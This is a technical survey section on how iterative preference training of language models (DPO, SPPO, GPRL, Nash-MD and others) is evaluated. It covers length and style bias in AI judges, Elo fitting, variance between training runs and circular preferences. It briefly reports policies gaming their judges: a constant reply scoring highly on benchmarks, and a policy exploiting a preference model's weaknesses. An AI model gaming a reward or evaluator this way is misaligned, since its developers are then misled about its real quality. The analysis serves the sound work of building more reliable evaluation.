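The first experiment compared two ways of training Mistral 7B with one round of DPO, using the same prompts and the same reward model to rank the answers. When trained on answers from other models, Mistral wrote answers averaging 1,623 characters and won 16.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. When trained on its own answers, it averaged 2,198 characters and won 25.2%. The difference in length-controlled win rate was much smaller, at 20.8% versus 23.7%.

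Shen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model's answers to the same prompt are very similar, which makes them hard for the reward model to rank. DPO then pushes the policy strongly towards one of two nearly equal answers. Their method, AIPO, changes the training objective to account for whether the model from the previous round already favoured the answer the reward model ranked higher.

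AIPO's results show how much a comparison between methods can depend on answer length. Starting from Mistral 7B, AIPO's raw win rate was 6.8 points higher than that of SPPO, another method that trains in rounds, but its length-controlled win rate was only 1.1 points higher. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AIPO led by 5.4 points raw and 7.4 points with length control, and its answers were slightly shorter than SPPO's.

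Later attempts to control length had mixed results. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), adding a length penalty to repeated DPO reduced the average length only from 1,709 to 1,689, and the length-controlled win rate fell by about one point. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports the opposite problem with another correction, R-DPO, which removed 77 to 89% of the length that ordinary DPO had added, but the policy then favoured the shorter answer on test pairs. For the larger of the study's two models, the judge's scores still ranked the training methods in order of answer length.

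Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, provide a clear recent example of why the raw win rate isn't enough. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by several methods and compared the results with GPT-4 Turbo's answers after three rounds, or three passes through the training data:

| Method and size of its reward model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
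|---|---|---|---|
| GPO, 2 billion parameters | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| GPO, 8 billion parameters | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |
| GPRL, 8 billion parameters | 48.3% | 56.5% | 1,600 |

GPO trains in rounds on comparisons from its reward model. GPRL, the team's own method, splits the reward into several dimensions, rescales each so that none can dominate, and reduces the weight of any that begins to take over during training. The first and last rows have the same raw win rate, but their length-controlled win rates differ by 19 points.

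The 56.5% is still an estimate. The judge picked GPT-4 Turbo's answers slightly more often than GPRL's, and the correction raises GPRL's win rate because its answers were shorter. GPRL also scored higher than GPO on three other benchmarks, which supports the ranking, although the same kind of judge scored those.

Umer and colleagues found that without the automatic reweighting, GPRL's length-controlled win rate declined in later passes. With the larger reward model, the reweighting added 3.7 points after three passes and 8.7 after five.

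Length can also grow when the reward comes from a checklist. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90% of the checklist's weight went to things an answer should include. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these requirements, but were no better at meeting requirements to leave something out.

### Formatting and style control

Two answers of equal length can still differ in headings, lists or bold text, and a judge may respond to these as well. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines preference data made by pairing answers from two models. For one pair of Olmo 2 models, the answers differed little in length, but training on them still gave poor results. The paper found that a simple classifier could tell which model had written an answer from formatting alone, such as bold text and hash marks. A policy trained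 on such data could learn one model's formatting instead of whatever made its answers better.

Dubois and colleagues note that their regression can include other features in the same way as length. For example, a developer could add a term for the difference in the number of bold phrases and set both that and the length difference to zero. This approach, known as style control, has the same limitations as length control. Each version has to vary its formatting enough for the regression to estimate the effect, and some formatting, such as a numbered list, may make instructions easier to follow. The effects of features that usually occur together are also hard to separate. For example, long answers tend to contain more headings and lists.

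Controlling for known features doesn't protect against weaknesses in the judge that nobody has thought to measure. In 2024, researchers found that giving the same reply to every prompt could earn a high score on benchmarks of this kind.

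## Comparing rounds directly in Anthropic's assistant and SPPO

A developer can also track progress without a fixed reference model, by having a judge compare successive versions directly. Anthropic did this with human judges in 2022, when it retrained an assistant about once a week. The 2024 paper on Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) scored three rounds of training both ways, and the two methods gave conflicting results for some of the later rounds.

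### Weekly versions of Anthropic's assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter language model. Anthropic started from a context-distilled model, which behaves much like a plain language model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with this model, and later with a version that usually drew 16 answers and used a reward model to pick one. These two stages produced about 140,000 comparisons. In the final, online stage, which lasted about five weeks, crowdworkers chatted with models already trained by RLHF, and Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week. This stage added 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness.

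To compare two models, Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with both at once and pick the better answer at each turn. It then calculated the win rate for each pair of models and fitted one Elo score per model to those rates. In the online stage, it often deployed several RLHF models at once, partly to collect these comparisons, which it also added to the training data.

Fitting one score per model means finding the scores that best match all the win rates together. Suppose version 2 beats version 1 60% of the time, version 3 beats version 2 60% of the time, and version 3 beats version 1 64% of the time. Adding the Elo gaps from the first two results puts version 3 ahead of version 1 by 141 points, but the direct comparison gives only 100. A fit that weights the three results equally gives 114. A chart of the fitted scores would not show this mismatch, so the win rates are worth publishing too.

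Like reward scores, Elo scores have no natural zero. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes a later Anthropic training method, notes beside a similar chart that "only differences are meaningful". Bai and colleagues made their scores easier to read by also showing how often crowdworkers would prefer each model to the context-distilled one. That model is still a frozen reference, but it serves only as a fixed point on the scale, and comparisons between any two models can contribute to the scores.

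Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers judged the models significantly better after online training. The training also improved the data, since the reward models rated more of the new answers as very good. The online models had more training data than the earlier ones, which could have explained the gain, so the team also ran a controlled experiment that held the amount of data and other settings fixed. In a separate test, crowdworkers preferred the online model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, a lead of 49 Elo points. Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to real-world tasks.

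The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think worker quality probably improved. When a crowdworker compares two models in the same conversation, the same standard applies to both, so a stricter crowdworker doesn't put either at a disadvantage. But the change is a problem when Anthropic combines comparisons from different weeks. If crowdworkers in the fifth week notice differences that those in the first week would have missed, the same improvement adds more Elo points in the fifth week.

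In the paper, Elo scores for context-distilled models of different sizes were closer together than scores for similar models in an earlier Anthropic study. The main reason was a change in how the models sampled their answers, but Bai and colleagues also suggest that the crowdworkers' expectations may have changed after using better models.

Different judging instructions can also change the scores. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. According to the paper, this is why harmlessness scores did not differ more between a model trained only for helpfulness and one also trained for harmlessness.

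### Three rounds of SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open chatbot, and divided about 60,000 prompts among three rounds. In each round, the latest version wrote five answers to every prompt. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared these answers with one another. The team kept the answers with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores and estimated how often each would beat an answer from the current version. SPPO then trains the next version towards this target:

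log(new probability of the answer / old probability) = η · (win rate − 1/2)

The constant η controls the size of the change. An answer that wins half the time keeps its old probability, and an answer that wins more often becomes more likely. In theory, repeating the update leads towards a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

SPPO used the same PairRM model in all three rounds, which avoided the changes in scale that come from retraining a reward model. But PairRM scores answers in pairs, so its gap between answers A and C can differ from the sum of its gaps between A and B and between B and C.

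Wu and colleagues also trained models with DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), using the same prompts and PairRM's preferences. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO always rewards a wider one. The table gives each version's results against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 and, in the last column, its average score on six tests with fixed correct answers, including GSM8K.

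| Version | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | GSM8K (mathematics) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.7% | 17.1% | 1,676 | 41.9% | 65.7% |
| DPO, round 1 | 20.4% | 23.8% | 1,723 | 40.3% | 65.6% |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.5% | 24.2% | 2,028 | 40.0% | 65.4% |
| DPO, round 3 | 23.4% | 22.3% | 2,189 | 32.3% | 64.5% |
| IPO, round 1 | 20.8% | 23.8% | 1,693 | 43.8% | 66.5% |
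| IPO, round 2 | 23.4% | 21.1% | 2,660 | 39.2% | 64.7% |
| IPO, round 3 | 22.5% | 20.1% | 2,760 | 37.5% | 64.7% |
| SPPO, round 1 | 23.5% | 24.8% | 1,855 | 43.8% | 66.7% |
| SPPO, round 2 | 27.6% | 26.9% | 2,019 | 44.4% | 66.8% |
| SPPO, round 3 | 31.0% | 28.5% | 2,163 | 42.7% | 66.4% |

SPPO's win rate rose in every round, with or without length control. Sampling error over 805 prompts can't explain the 7.5-point rise in the raw win rate from the first round to the third. The length-controlled win rate rose only 1.6 points from the second round to the third, about one standard error, which is weak evidence that the third round helped.

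Longer answers don't explain most of SPPO's progress. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used two answers instead of five to estimate the win rates for training. Answers then averaged 1,948 characters in the first round and 1,961 in the third, but the length-controlled win rate still rose from 23.9% to 28.3%.

### PairRM's verdict on the same versions

Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to compare the versions directly. For all three methods, each newer version beat the previous one. SPPO and IPO beat DPO in every round. SPPO beat IPO in the first two rounds but lost to it in the third.

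Against GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, DPO and IPO both had lower win rates in the third round than in the second. These drops are small enough to be chance, but DPO's score on GSM8K also fell by 7.7 points, about four standard errors on a test of 1,319 problems. The third IPO version scored 22.5% against GPT-4 Turbo and the third SPPO version 31.0%, a gap of 76 Elo points. Under Bradley-Terry, SPPO should have won about 61% of direct comparisons with IPO, but IPO came out ahead with PairRM as the judge.

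PairRM was far from an independent judge, because it supplied the preferences for training and the team chose the training settings by PairRM's win rates on held-out prompts. Each new version had therefore been trained further towards PairRM's preferences, including any mistaken ones, as in Meta's tests with its own reward models.

Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's win to PairRM's preference for long answers. This is plausible, since the third IPO version's answers were 28% longer than SPPO's, but another of their results complicates the explanation. When they used PairRM to select the best of 16 answers from the starting model, the average length fell from 1,676 characters to 1,529. For the third SPPO version, selection hardly changed the length. PairRM may still favour length among IPO's answers, but it did not generally pick longer ones.

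Using PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers also tests whether its rankings still match GPT-4 Turbo's after training. This raised SPPO's length-controlled win rate by 3.9 points in the first round, 4.3 in the second and 3.6 in the third. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO had not over-optimised against PairRM. They don't report these figures for IPO, where the two models' judgments differed most.

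The judge changed along with the opponent, so the conflict doesn't prove that direct comparison is worse than a frozen reference. GPT-4 Turbo compared each version's answers with its own, while PairRM compared the versions with each other. A direct comparison of the second and third DPO versions by GPT-4 Turbo would have shown how much of the conflict came from the judge.

The standard tests don't depend on either judge. DPO's average score on them fell in every round, while IPO's peaked in the first and SPPO's in the second. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences may sometimes reduce general ability. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) similarly found that models trained with DPO can lose much of their accuracy on GSM8K.

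But preference training doesn't always have this effect. When Wu and colleagues applied SPPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average over the six tests rose in every round, from 68.4% to 70.3%, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 38.8%. More than half of the gain on the tests came from TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The GSM8K score fell from 75.9% to 74.9%.

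### Variation between training runs

Wu and colleagues report a single score for each method and round. Repeating the training with different random seeds would have produced different models and perhaps different scores. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by training each configuration three times.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts in each. One of their methods was iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), which has a similar goal to SPPO but doesn't estimate a win rate for each answer. They tested it on Arena-Hard with GPT-4-0314 as the baseline and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The starting model scored 36.4%. INPO's mean score over the three runs was 52.37% after the second round and fell to 50.83% after the third.

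The third-round scores had a standard deviation of 1.85 points across three runs, so their mean has a standard error of 1.85/√3 = 1.07 points. If the second round varied as much and the two rounds are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. That is almost exactly the size of the fall, so the third round may have made INPO slightly worse, had no effect or helped. The estimate of 1.85 is also very rough because it comes from only three runs. If the scores are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 1 point to nearly 12.

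Variation between runs differs from sampling error over prompts. All three runs answered the same 500 Arena-Hard prompts. If those prompts happen to suit INPO, all three scores are too high, and the standard deviation between runs doesn't reflect this. With 500 prompts and a score near 50%, sampling error adds about 2.2 points of uncertainty. Testing one model on 50,000 prompts would almost eliminate it, but wouldn't show whether another training run would score as well.

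A developer deciding whether to release the second version or the third already has both models and needs to know which one answers users' prompts better, so the relevant uncertainty is sampling error over prompts. Deciding whether a third round of INPO is usually worth its cost requires several training runs, because a single run might have done well by chance.

Repeated runs also help when comparing methods. Nan and colleagues' method, DENPO, scored 55.10% on Arena-Hard after three rounds at its best setting, 4.27 points more than INPO. That lead is 2.6 standard errors, which would be significant with many runs, but with three per method the threshold is about 2.8. The evidence is stronger on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, where DENPO leads by 4.64 points, more than seven standard errors.

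### Resolution and accumulated errors

Comparing each version with the previous one usually keeps the win rate near 50%, which avoids saturation. But to measure total progress over several rounds, the developer has to add up these results, and their errors accumulate.

Suppose again that each of five rounds adds 100 Elo points, and that the developer tests each version on 805 fresh prompts. If Bradley-Terry holds, the standard errors are as follows:

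| Quantity | Frozen supervised model as reference | Comparison with the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the fifth round | 35 Elo points | 13 Elo points |
| Total gain over five rounds | 27 Elo points | 29 Elo points |

Direct comparison measures the latest gain much more precisely. Testing every version on the same prompts and pairing the results would reduce the 35-point error to about 25 points if the correlation were 0.5, still nearly twice the error of direct comparison. For the total gain, the two methods are about equally precise after five rounds. If progress is slower, the frozen reference is more precise, because its win rates stay further from 100% while the errors from chaining direct comparisons still accumulate.

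The error of a chain grows with the square root of the number of rounds if each comparison uses fresh prompts and has independent errors. Reusing the same prompts and stored answers in every comparison can reduce this error. If the third version by chance wrote unusually good answers, it would look too strong against the second version, and the fourth would look too weak against it. These errors partly cancel when the developer adds the results.

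A slow decline is easy to miss when each round is compared only with the previous one. If each round loses 10 Elo points, every new version wins about 48.6% of comparisons with the one before it. On 805 prompts, this is less than one standard error below 50%, so a developer who only checks for a significant loss would probably accept most of these versions. After ten rounds, the model has lost 100 points and would win only 36% of comparisons with the original. Adding up the ten results gives a loss of about 2.6 standard errors. Comparing the first and last versions directly takes only one test and gives a loss of about eight standard errors.

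One of Nan and colleagues' experiments contains a larger decline. They continued a single INPO run to a sixth round, and its Arena-Hard score ended at 33.8%, down from 51.8% at its best earlier checkpoint. This loss of about 129 Elo points left the model below its starting score of 36.4%. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, its length-controlled win rate was 37.8%, still well above the starting model's 28.6%. If the Arena-Hard loss had been spread evenly over three rounds, each version would have won about 44% of comparisons with the previous one. A developer would probably have noticed each decline on 500 prompts, but would have had to add them up to discover that most of the earlier progress was lost.

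A win rate near 50% may also mean that the judge can't distinguish between the two versions. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both answers had high scores. They suggest that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that their scores are naturally close together. In later rounds, a judge with this weakness would make real gains look smaller.

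A developer can reduce these problems by also comparing each version with some older ones. If the sixth version beats the fifth, it should usually do even better against the third. A loss to the third would suggest either a decline that comparisons between consecutive versions had missed or circular preferences. Testing every pair quickly gets expensive with human judges, since ten versions make 45 pairs, but adding one older opponent per round only doubles the number of comparisons.

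## Circular preferences and the choice among twenty baselines

A judge can prefer answer A to answer B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores fits these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. When preferences are circular, a policy's win rate against a frozen reference can rise even though the judge prefers the earlier version.

Suppose a judge compares answers on accuracy, clarity and completeness and picks whichever does better on at least two of them. Three answers to a prompt rank as follows:

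| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and completeness, and C beats A on clarity and completeness. If C is the reference and the policy moves from A in round one to B in round two, its win rate rises from 0% to 100%, even though B loses to A in a direct comparison.

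On a real test set the effect would be smaller. If the judge's preferences form this cycle on 10% of prompts and split evenly on the rest, the win rate against C rises from 45% to 55%, even though the second version wins only 45% of direct comparisons with the first. If half of the cycles ran the other way, they would cancel out and every win rate would be 50%. Cycles distort the trend only when more of them run one way than the other.

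### How consistent judgements can form a cycle

Each column of the table could also be one rater's ranking. All three raters are then consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) traces the study of such cycles to Condorcet in 1785 and notes that they are very common when the alternatives are nearly equal. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) argues that the pooled preferences of many raters are unlikely to be transitive (free of such cycles), even if each rater's are. Human win rates usually pool raters this way.

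Cycles between policies can arise even with a single judge who scores every answer consistently, because a policy's answers vary in quality. Suppose three versions each give one of three equally likely answers, with these quality scores:

- Version A: 2, 4 or 9
- Version B: 1, 6 or 8
- Version C: 3, 5 or 7

All three versions have an average score of 5. If the judge always picks the answer with the higher score, A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. With C as the reference, moving from A to B raises the win rate from 44% to 56%, although B wins only 44% of the time against A. This is an example of the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, and improving the judge would not remove it.

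One person's choices can also be circular. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who picks the more experienced of two job applicants if their IQ scores are within three points of each other, and the more intelligent one otherwise. The employer ignores each small difference in intelligence, but several of them can add up to a difference large enough to decide the choice.

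Tversky looked for this pattern in choices between five gambles, whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He screened 18 Harvard students and tested the eight who seemed likely to show it. Each saw every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had circular preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five of them.

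This evidence is disputed. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and argues there is still no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries based on the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice. Tversky's experiment and theirs both used options built to produce cycles, so we can't infer from them how often cycles occur in ordinary judgements of chatbot answers.

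Tversky's rule would be particularly misleading for a developer who compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a judge picks the more accurate answer if accuracy differs by more than three points, and otherwise picks the better-written one. If every round improves the writing but lowers accuracy by two points, each version beats its predecessor. But the third version loses to the first because it is four points less accurate. Using the first version as the fixed reference would reveal the problem here.

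### Twenty models as judges' test cases

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often language-model judges contradict themselves and how this affects rankings. GPT-4 Turbo compared every pair of 20 models on their answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, so each model could serve as the baseline. They also studied four groups of three models more closely, with both GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. The judges saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four probabilities of preferring a given answer.

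The first of their two measures is the percentage of prompts on which the judge's three verdicts contradict one another. An average probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. This measure ignores the size of a contradiction. If the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, the prompt counts as nontransitive whether A's chance of beating C is 49% (a tie) or 0% (a loss).

The second measure takes the size into account. For each pair of models, Xu and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to predict the judge's probability from its probabilities for the other two pairs. They measured the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities with a standard distance between probability distributions, then averaged it over the three pairs and all prompts.

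The table shows the first measure, along with the results when the team removed the range that counted as a tie.

| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-4 Turbo, no tie range | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tie range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart: GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral 7B | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One strong, two similar: GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
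| Two similar, one weak: Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral 7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All similar: Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Most of the contradictions involve ties. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the group of similar models had contradictory verdicts on 68 of the 805 prompts, but on only 23 without the tie range. *TrustJudge* (2025) also found that most contradictions came from ties, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a 2026 estimate that 85% to 90% do.

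A contradiction that depends on a tie can be harmless. Suppose A beats C with probability 51.5%, C beats B with probability 51.5%, and A beats B with probability 53%. These numbers fit the Bradley-Terry model, but the measure counts the first two as ties and the third as a win, so it classifies the prompt as nontransitive. The percentages computed without the tie range are a better guide to how often the judge's preferences form a full cycle.

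Ties also explain much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor result. In each group of three, the order of the answers affected at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging over both orders put many of its probabilities near 50%. Without the tie range, its rate of circular preferences was at most 2%, far below the 25% expected from a coin toss for each pair.

But a low rate of cycles doesn't make GPT-3.5 Turbo a good judge. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, may determine its verdicts. A judge that always picked the longest answer would never produce a cycle. On the second measure, which doesn't depend on the tie range, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 0.26 for every group, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.11 to 0.14.

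Later judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found three-way cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The prompts and procedure differed from those used with GPT-4 Turbo, so comparing the rates can't establish whether judges have improved since then.

### Why similar versions are vulnerable

Xu and colleagues extended the analysis to every group of three among the 20 models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, both measures were highest when the models were closest in performance. Successive rounds of RLHF usually produce similar versions, so comparisons between rounds are probably among the more vulnerable. However, the 20 models came from many developers, and versions of a single chatbot might behave differently.

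The reference also affects how many contradictions to expect. Two similar versions and a much weaker reference resemble the third row of the table, with full cycles on about 1% of prompts. If the reference is as good as the versions, the last row is a better guide, with full cycles on nearly 3%. A reference close to the versions in quality gives the best resolution but may also produce more cycles.

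If all 23 full cycles in the last row ran in the same direction, they could raise one version's win rate by up to 2.9 points relative to another version that the judge prefers on those prompts. That is more than the 1.6-point rise in SPPO's length-controlled win rate in its third round. Cycles in opposite directions would cancel out, so the real effect is probably smaller.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* interprets these contradictions more favourably, arguing that even a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on close pairs, where people also disagree. If two answers are equally good, a judge has no reason to favour either one, and small influences can decide the verdict. Such contradictions would then reflect the closeness of the answers more than a defect in the judge.

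### Rankings under different baselines

Ranking the 20 models by win rate against each possible baseline gives 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in a pair of rankings. Xu and colleagues conclude that rankings based on a single baseline are unreliable.

Circular preferences may not cause all of these changes. Sampling error alone can make two neighbouring models swap places if they are nearly equal, and each swap changes both models' ranks. Changing the baseline can also reorder models that differ in consistency, as in the earlier example of the steady and erratic versions. The percentages don't show how far models moved, so they don't imply that a poor model could reach the top with the right baseline.

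Xu and colleagues found no full cycle among whole models when they averaged over both presentation orders, because contradictions on individual prompts were too rare or too mixed in direction to produce one. The direct comparisons therefore ranked the models consistently, though win rates against a particular baseline could rank them differently.

This is useful when a version passes the reference. If round three wins 47% of comparisons with the reference and round four wins 53%, then, allowing for sampling error, round four also beats round three unless the three models form a full cycle. A rise from 63% to 69% doesn't show that the later version beats the earlier one, because both already beat the reference.

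The order can be unclear even without a cycle. In the study, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. A developer who used Claude 3 Opus as the reference would put GPT-4 Turbo about 33 Elo points ahead of GPT-4o, although the two were level in direct comparisons.

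The difference between 68% and 72% is weak evidence of circular preferences. Pooling prompts of different difficulty can also cause a difference like this. If we treat the three win rates as independent, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, although the true standard error is probably smaller because the comparisons share the same prompts. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also scored its own answers in two of the three comparisons.

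### Position bias and cycles

Position bias can create a cycle on its own. Suppose a judge can't distinguish between three answers and always picks the first one in each pair. If it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Averaging over both orders turns all three verdicts into ties.

For the group of similar models, the order of the answers did not change GPT-4 Turbo's preference in any of the three pairs on 217 prompts. Its preferences were nontransitive on only one of those prompts, compared with 67 of the other 588. Position bias may not have caused all 67, because a judge is more likely both to be swayed by order and to contradict itself when answers are similar in quality.

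Xu and colleagues tested the effect of order more directly by comparing a randomly chosen order with averaging over both orders. With GPT-4 Turbo, averaging reduced nontransitivity by 17% to 44%, and least for the group of similar models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaging slightly increased nontransitivity, probably because it produced so many near-ties.

When GPT-4 Turbo judged each comparison once, with the two responses in random order, the overall win rates of three models formed a cycle. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Across 50 repetitions of this single-call procedure, win rates between models departed from the Bradley-Terry predictions by about a third more, on average, than with the full procedure. Judging both orders is therefore worth the extra calls when versions are close.

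Changing the judge's instructions helped little. Giving GPT-4 Turbo a checklist of what a good answer should contain reduced the number of nontransitive prompts in the group of similar models from 68 to 64. Asking it to explain its reasoning first made its verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers, but the number of nontransitive prompts rose to 153. Reducing position bias therefore doesn't guarantee fewer nontransitive prompts.

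Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining contradictions to the judge's criteria, which may conflict when answers are similar, as in the example with accuracy, clarity and completeness. Only one of the 217 prompts was nontransitive in the group of similar models, so that group provides little evidence for this explanation, at least with the standard instructions.

### Tournaments instead of one baseline

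Xu and colleagues propose replacing the single baseline with a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other. They fit one Bradley-Terry strength per model to all the results, and check the resulting rankings against Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking of the same models.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs of models in the same order as in Chatbot Arena |
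|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline, raw | 81.4% | 63.2% | 155 of 190 |
| Round-robin, raw | 85.4% | 68.4% | 160 of 190 |
| One baseline, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 173 of 190 |
| Round-robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 177 of 190 |

Spearman's correlation compares the models' ranks. Kendall's depends on how many pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings, so it gives the last column. The tournament put four or five more pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena, while controlling for length without a tournament corrected 18 pairs. With only 20 models, a gain of four pairs could be partly chance. A developer with a limited budget should probably correct for length first.

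A tournament in which each of 20 models meets every other takes 190 comparisons, while comparing the others with a single baseline takes 19. With 805 prompts and four judgements of each pair of answers, the tournament needs about 612,000 judgements and the single baseline about 61,000. Xu and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs fewer judgements than the full tournament, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), based partly on Swiss-system tournaments, in which players meet opponents of similar strength.

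SWIM adds one model at a time. It first compares the new model with a randomly chosen opponent to get a rough estimate of its strength. It then repeatedly picks the remaining opponent closest in estimated strength, updating the estimate after each comparison. A twentieth model would need five comparisons instead of 19. SWIM's correlations with Chatbot Arena were almost identical to those of the full tournament.

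Fitting one strength per model can't represent a cycle, so a tournament only averages over it, and the average depends on which models take part. In the first worked example, A, B and C each win one of their two matches, so they rank equally. If we add a copy of C, A wins one of three matches and B wins two. B now ranks above A, although A still beats it every time. A developer whose tournament consists mainly of recent versions of one chatbot could have the same problem, because those versions may have similar weaknesses.

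### A policy that no other policy beats

Preferences form a cycle when, for example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Every answer loses to another, so there is no single best answer. But a policy that gives all three equally often has a 50% win rate against each of them, counting a draw as half a win. Against A, it draws when it gives A, loses when it gives B, and wins when it gives C.

Researchers call such a policy the von Neumann winner. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) describes it as a randomised policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. In symbols, it is the policy π that achieves

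max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The von Neumann winner is the policy π that has the highest result against its strongest opponent π′. Swamy and colleagues explain that a von Neumann winner always exists, even when no single answer beats all the others. If one reward function explains the preferences, the von Neumann winner is the policy that maximises that reward.

A policy trained to beat one fixed opponent can end up far from the von Neumann winner. In the worked example, the best response to C is to give B every time, which wins 100% of the time. The mixture of all three answers wins only 50% against C, so a developer who used C as the reference would reject it in favor of B, even though A beats B every time and nothing beats the mixture. Choosing checkpoints by their win rate against the reference, as Lee and colleagues did, has the same effect in a weaker form.

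In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed training towards the von Neumann winner. If two players compete to produce the preferred answer and both use this policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Wu and colleagues designed SPPO with the same goal.

The team trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, all starting from the same supervised model. In their method, Nash-MD, a preference model compares the policy's summaries with those of an opponent that blends the current policy with the supervised model. They varied the supervised model's share of the blend from 0%, where the policy trains against itself, to 100%, where it trains only against the frozen supervised model.

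A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the finished policies on 2,000 samples per pair, which gives a 95% confidence interval of at most ±2.3 points. The table includes a policy trained by ordinary RLHF with a reward model.

| Policy | Against the supervised model | Against the RLHF policy | Against Nash-MD with a 12.5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | | 40.2% |
| Nash-MD, 12.5% share | 98.2% | 59.8% | |
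| Trained against itself | 98.3% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| Trained only against the supervised model | 94.3% | 14.8% | 16.3% |

The policy trained only against the supervised model beat it 94.3% of the time but lost badly to the other policies. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have exploited weaknesses in how the preference model judges comparisons with this one opponent. But its win rate against the supervised model was the lowest of the 13 trained policies, so it isn't a clear example of doing well against the training opponent and badly against others. It may have learned less once it was winning nearly every comparison with its weak opponent.

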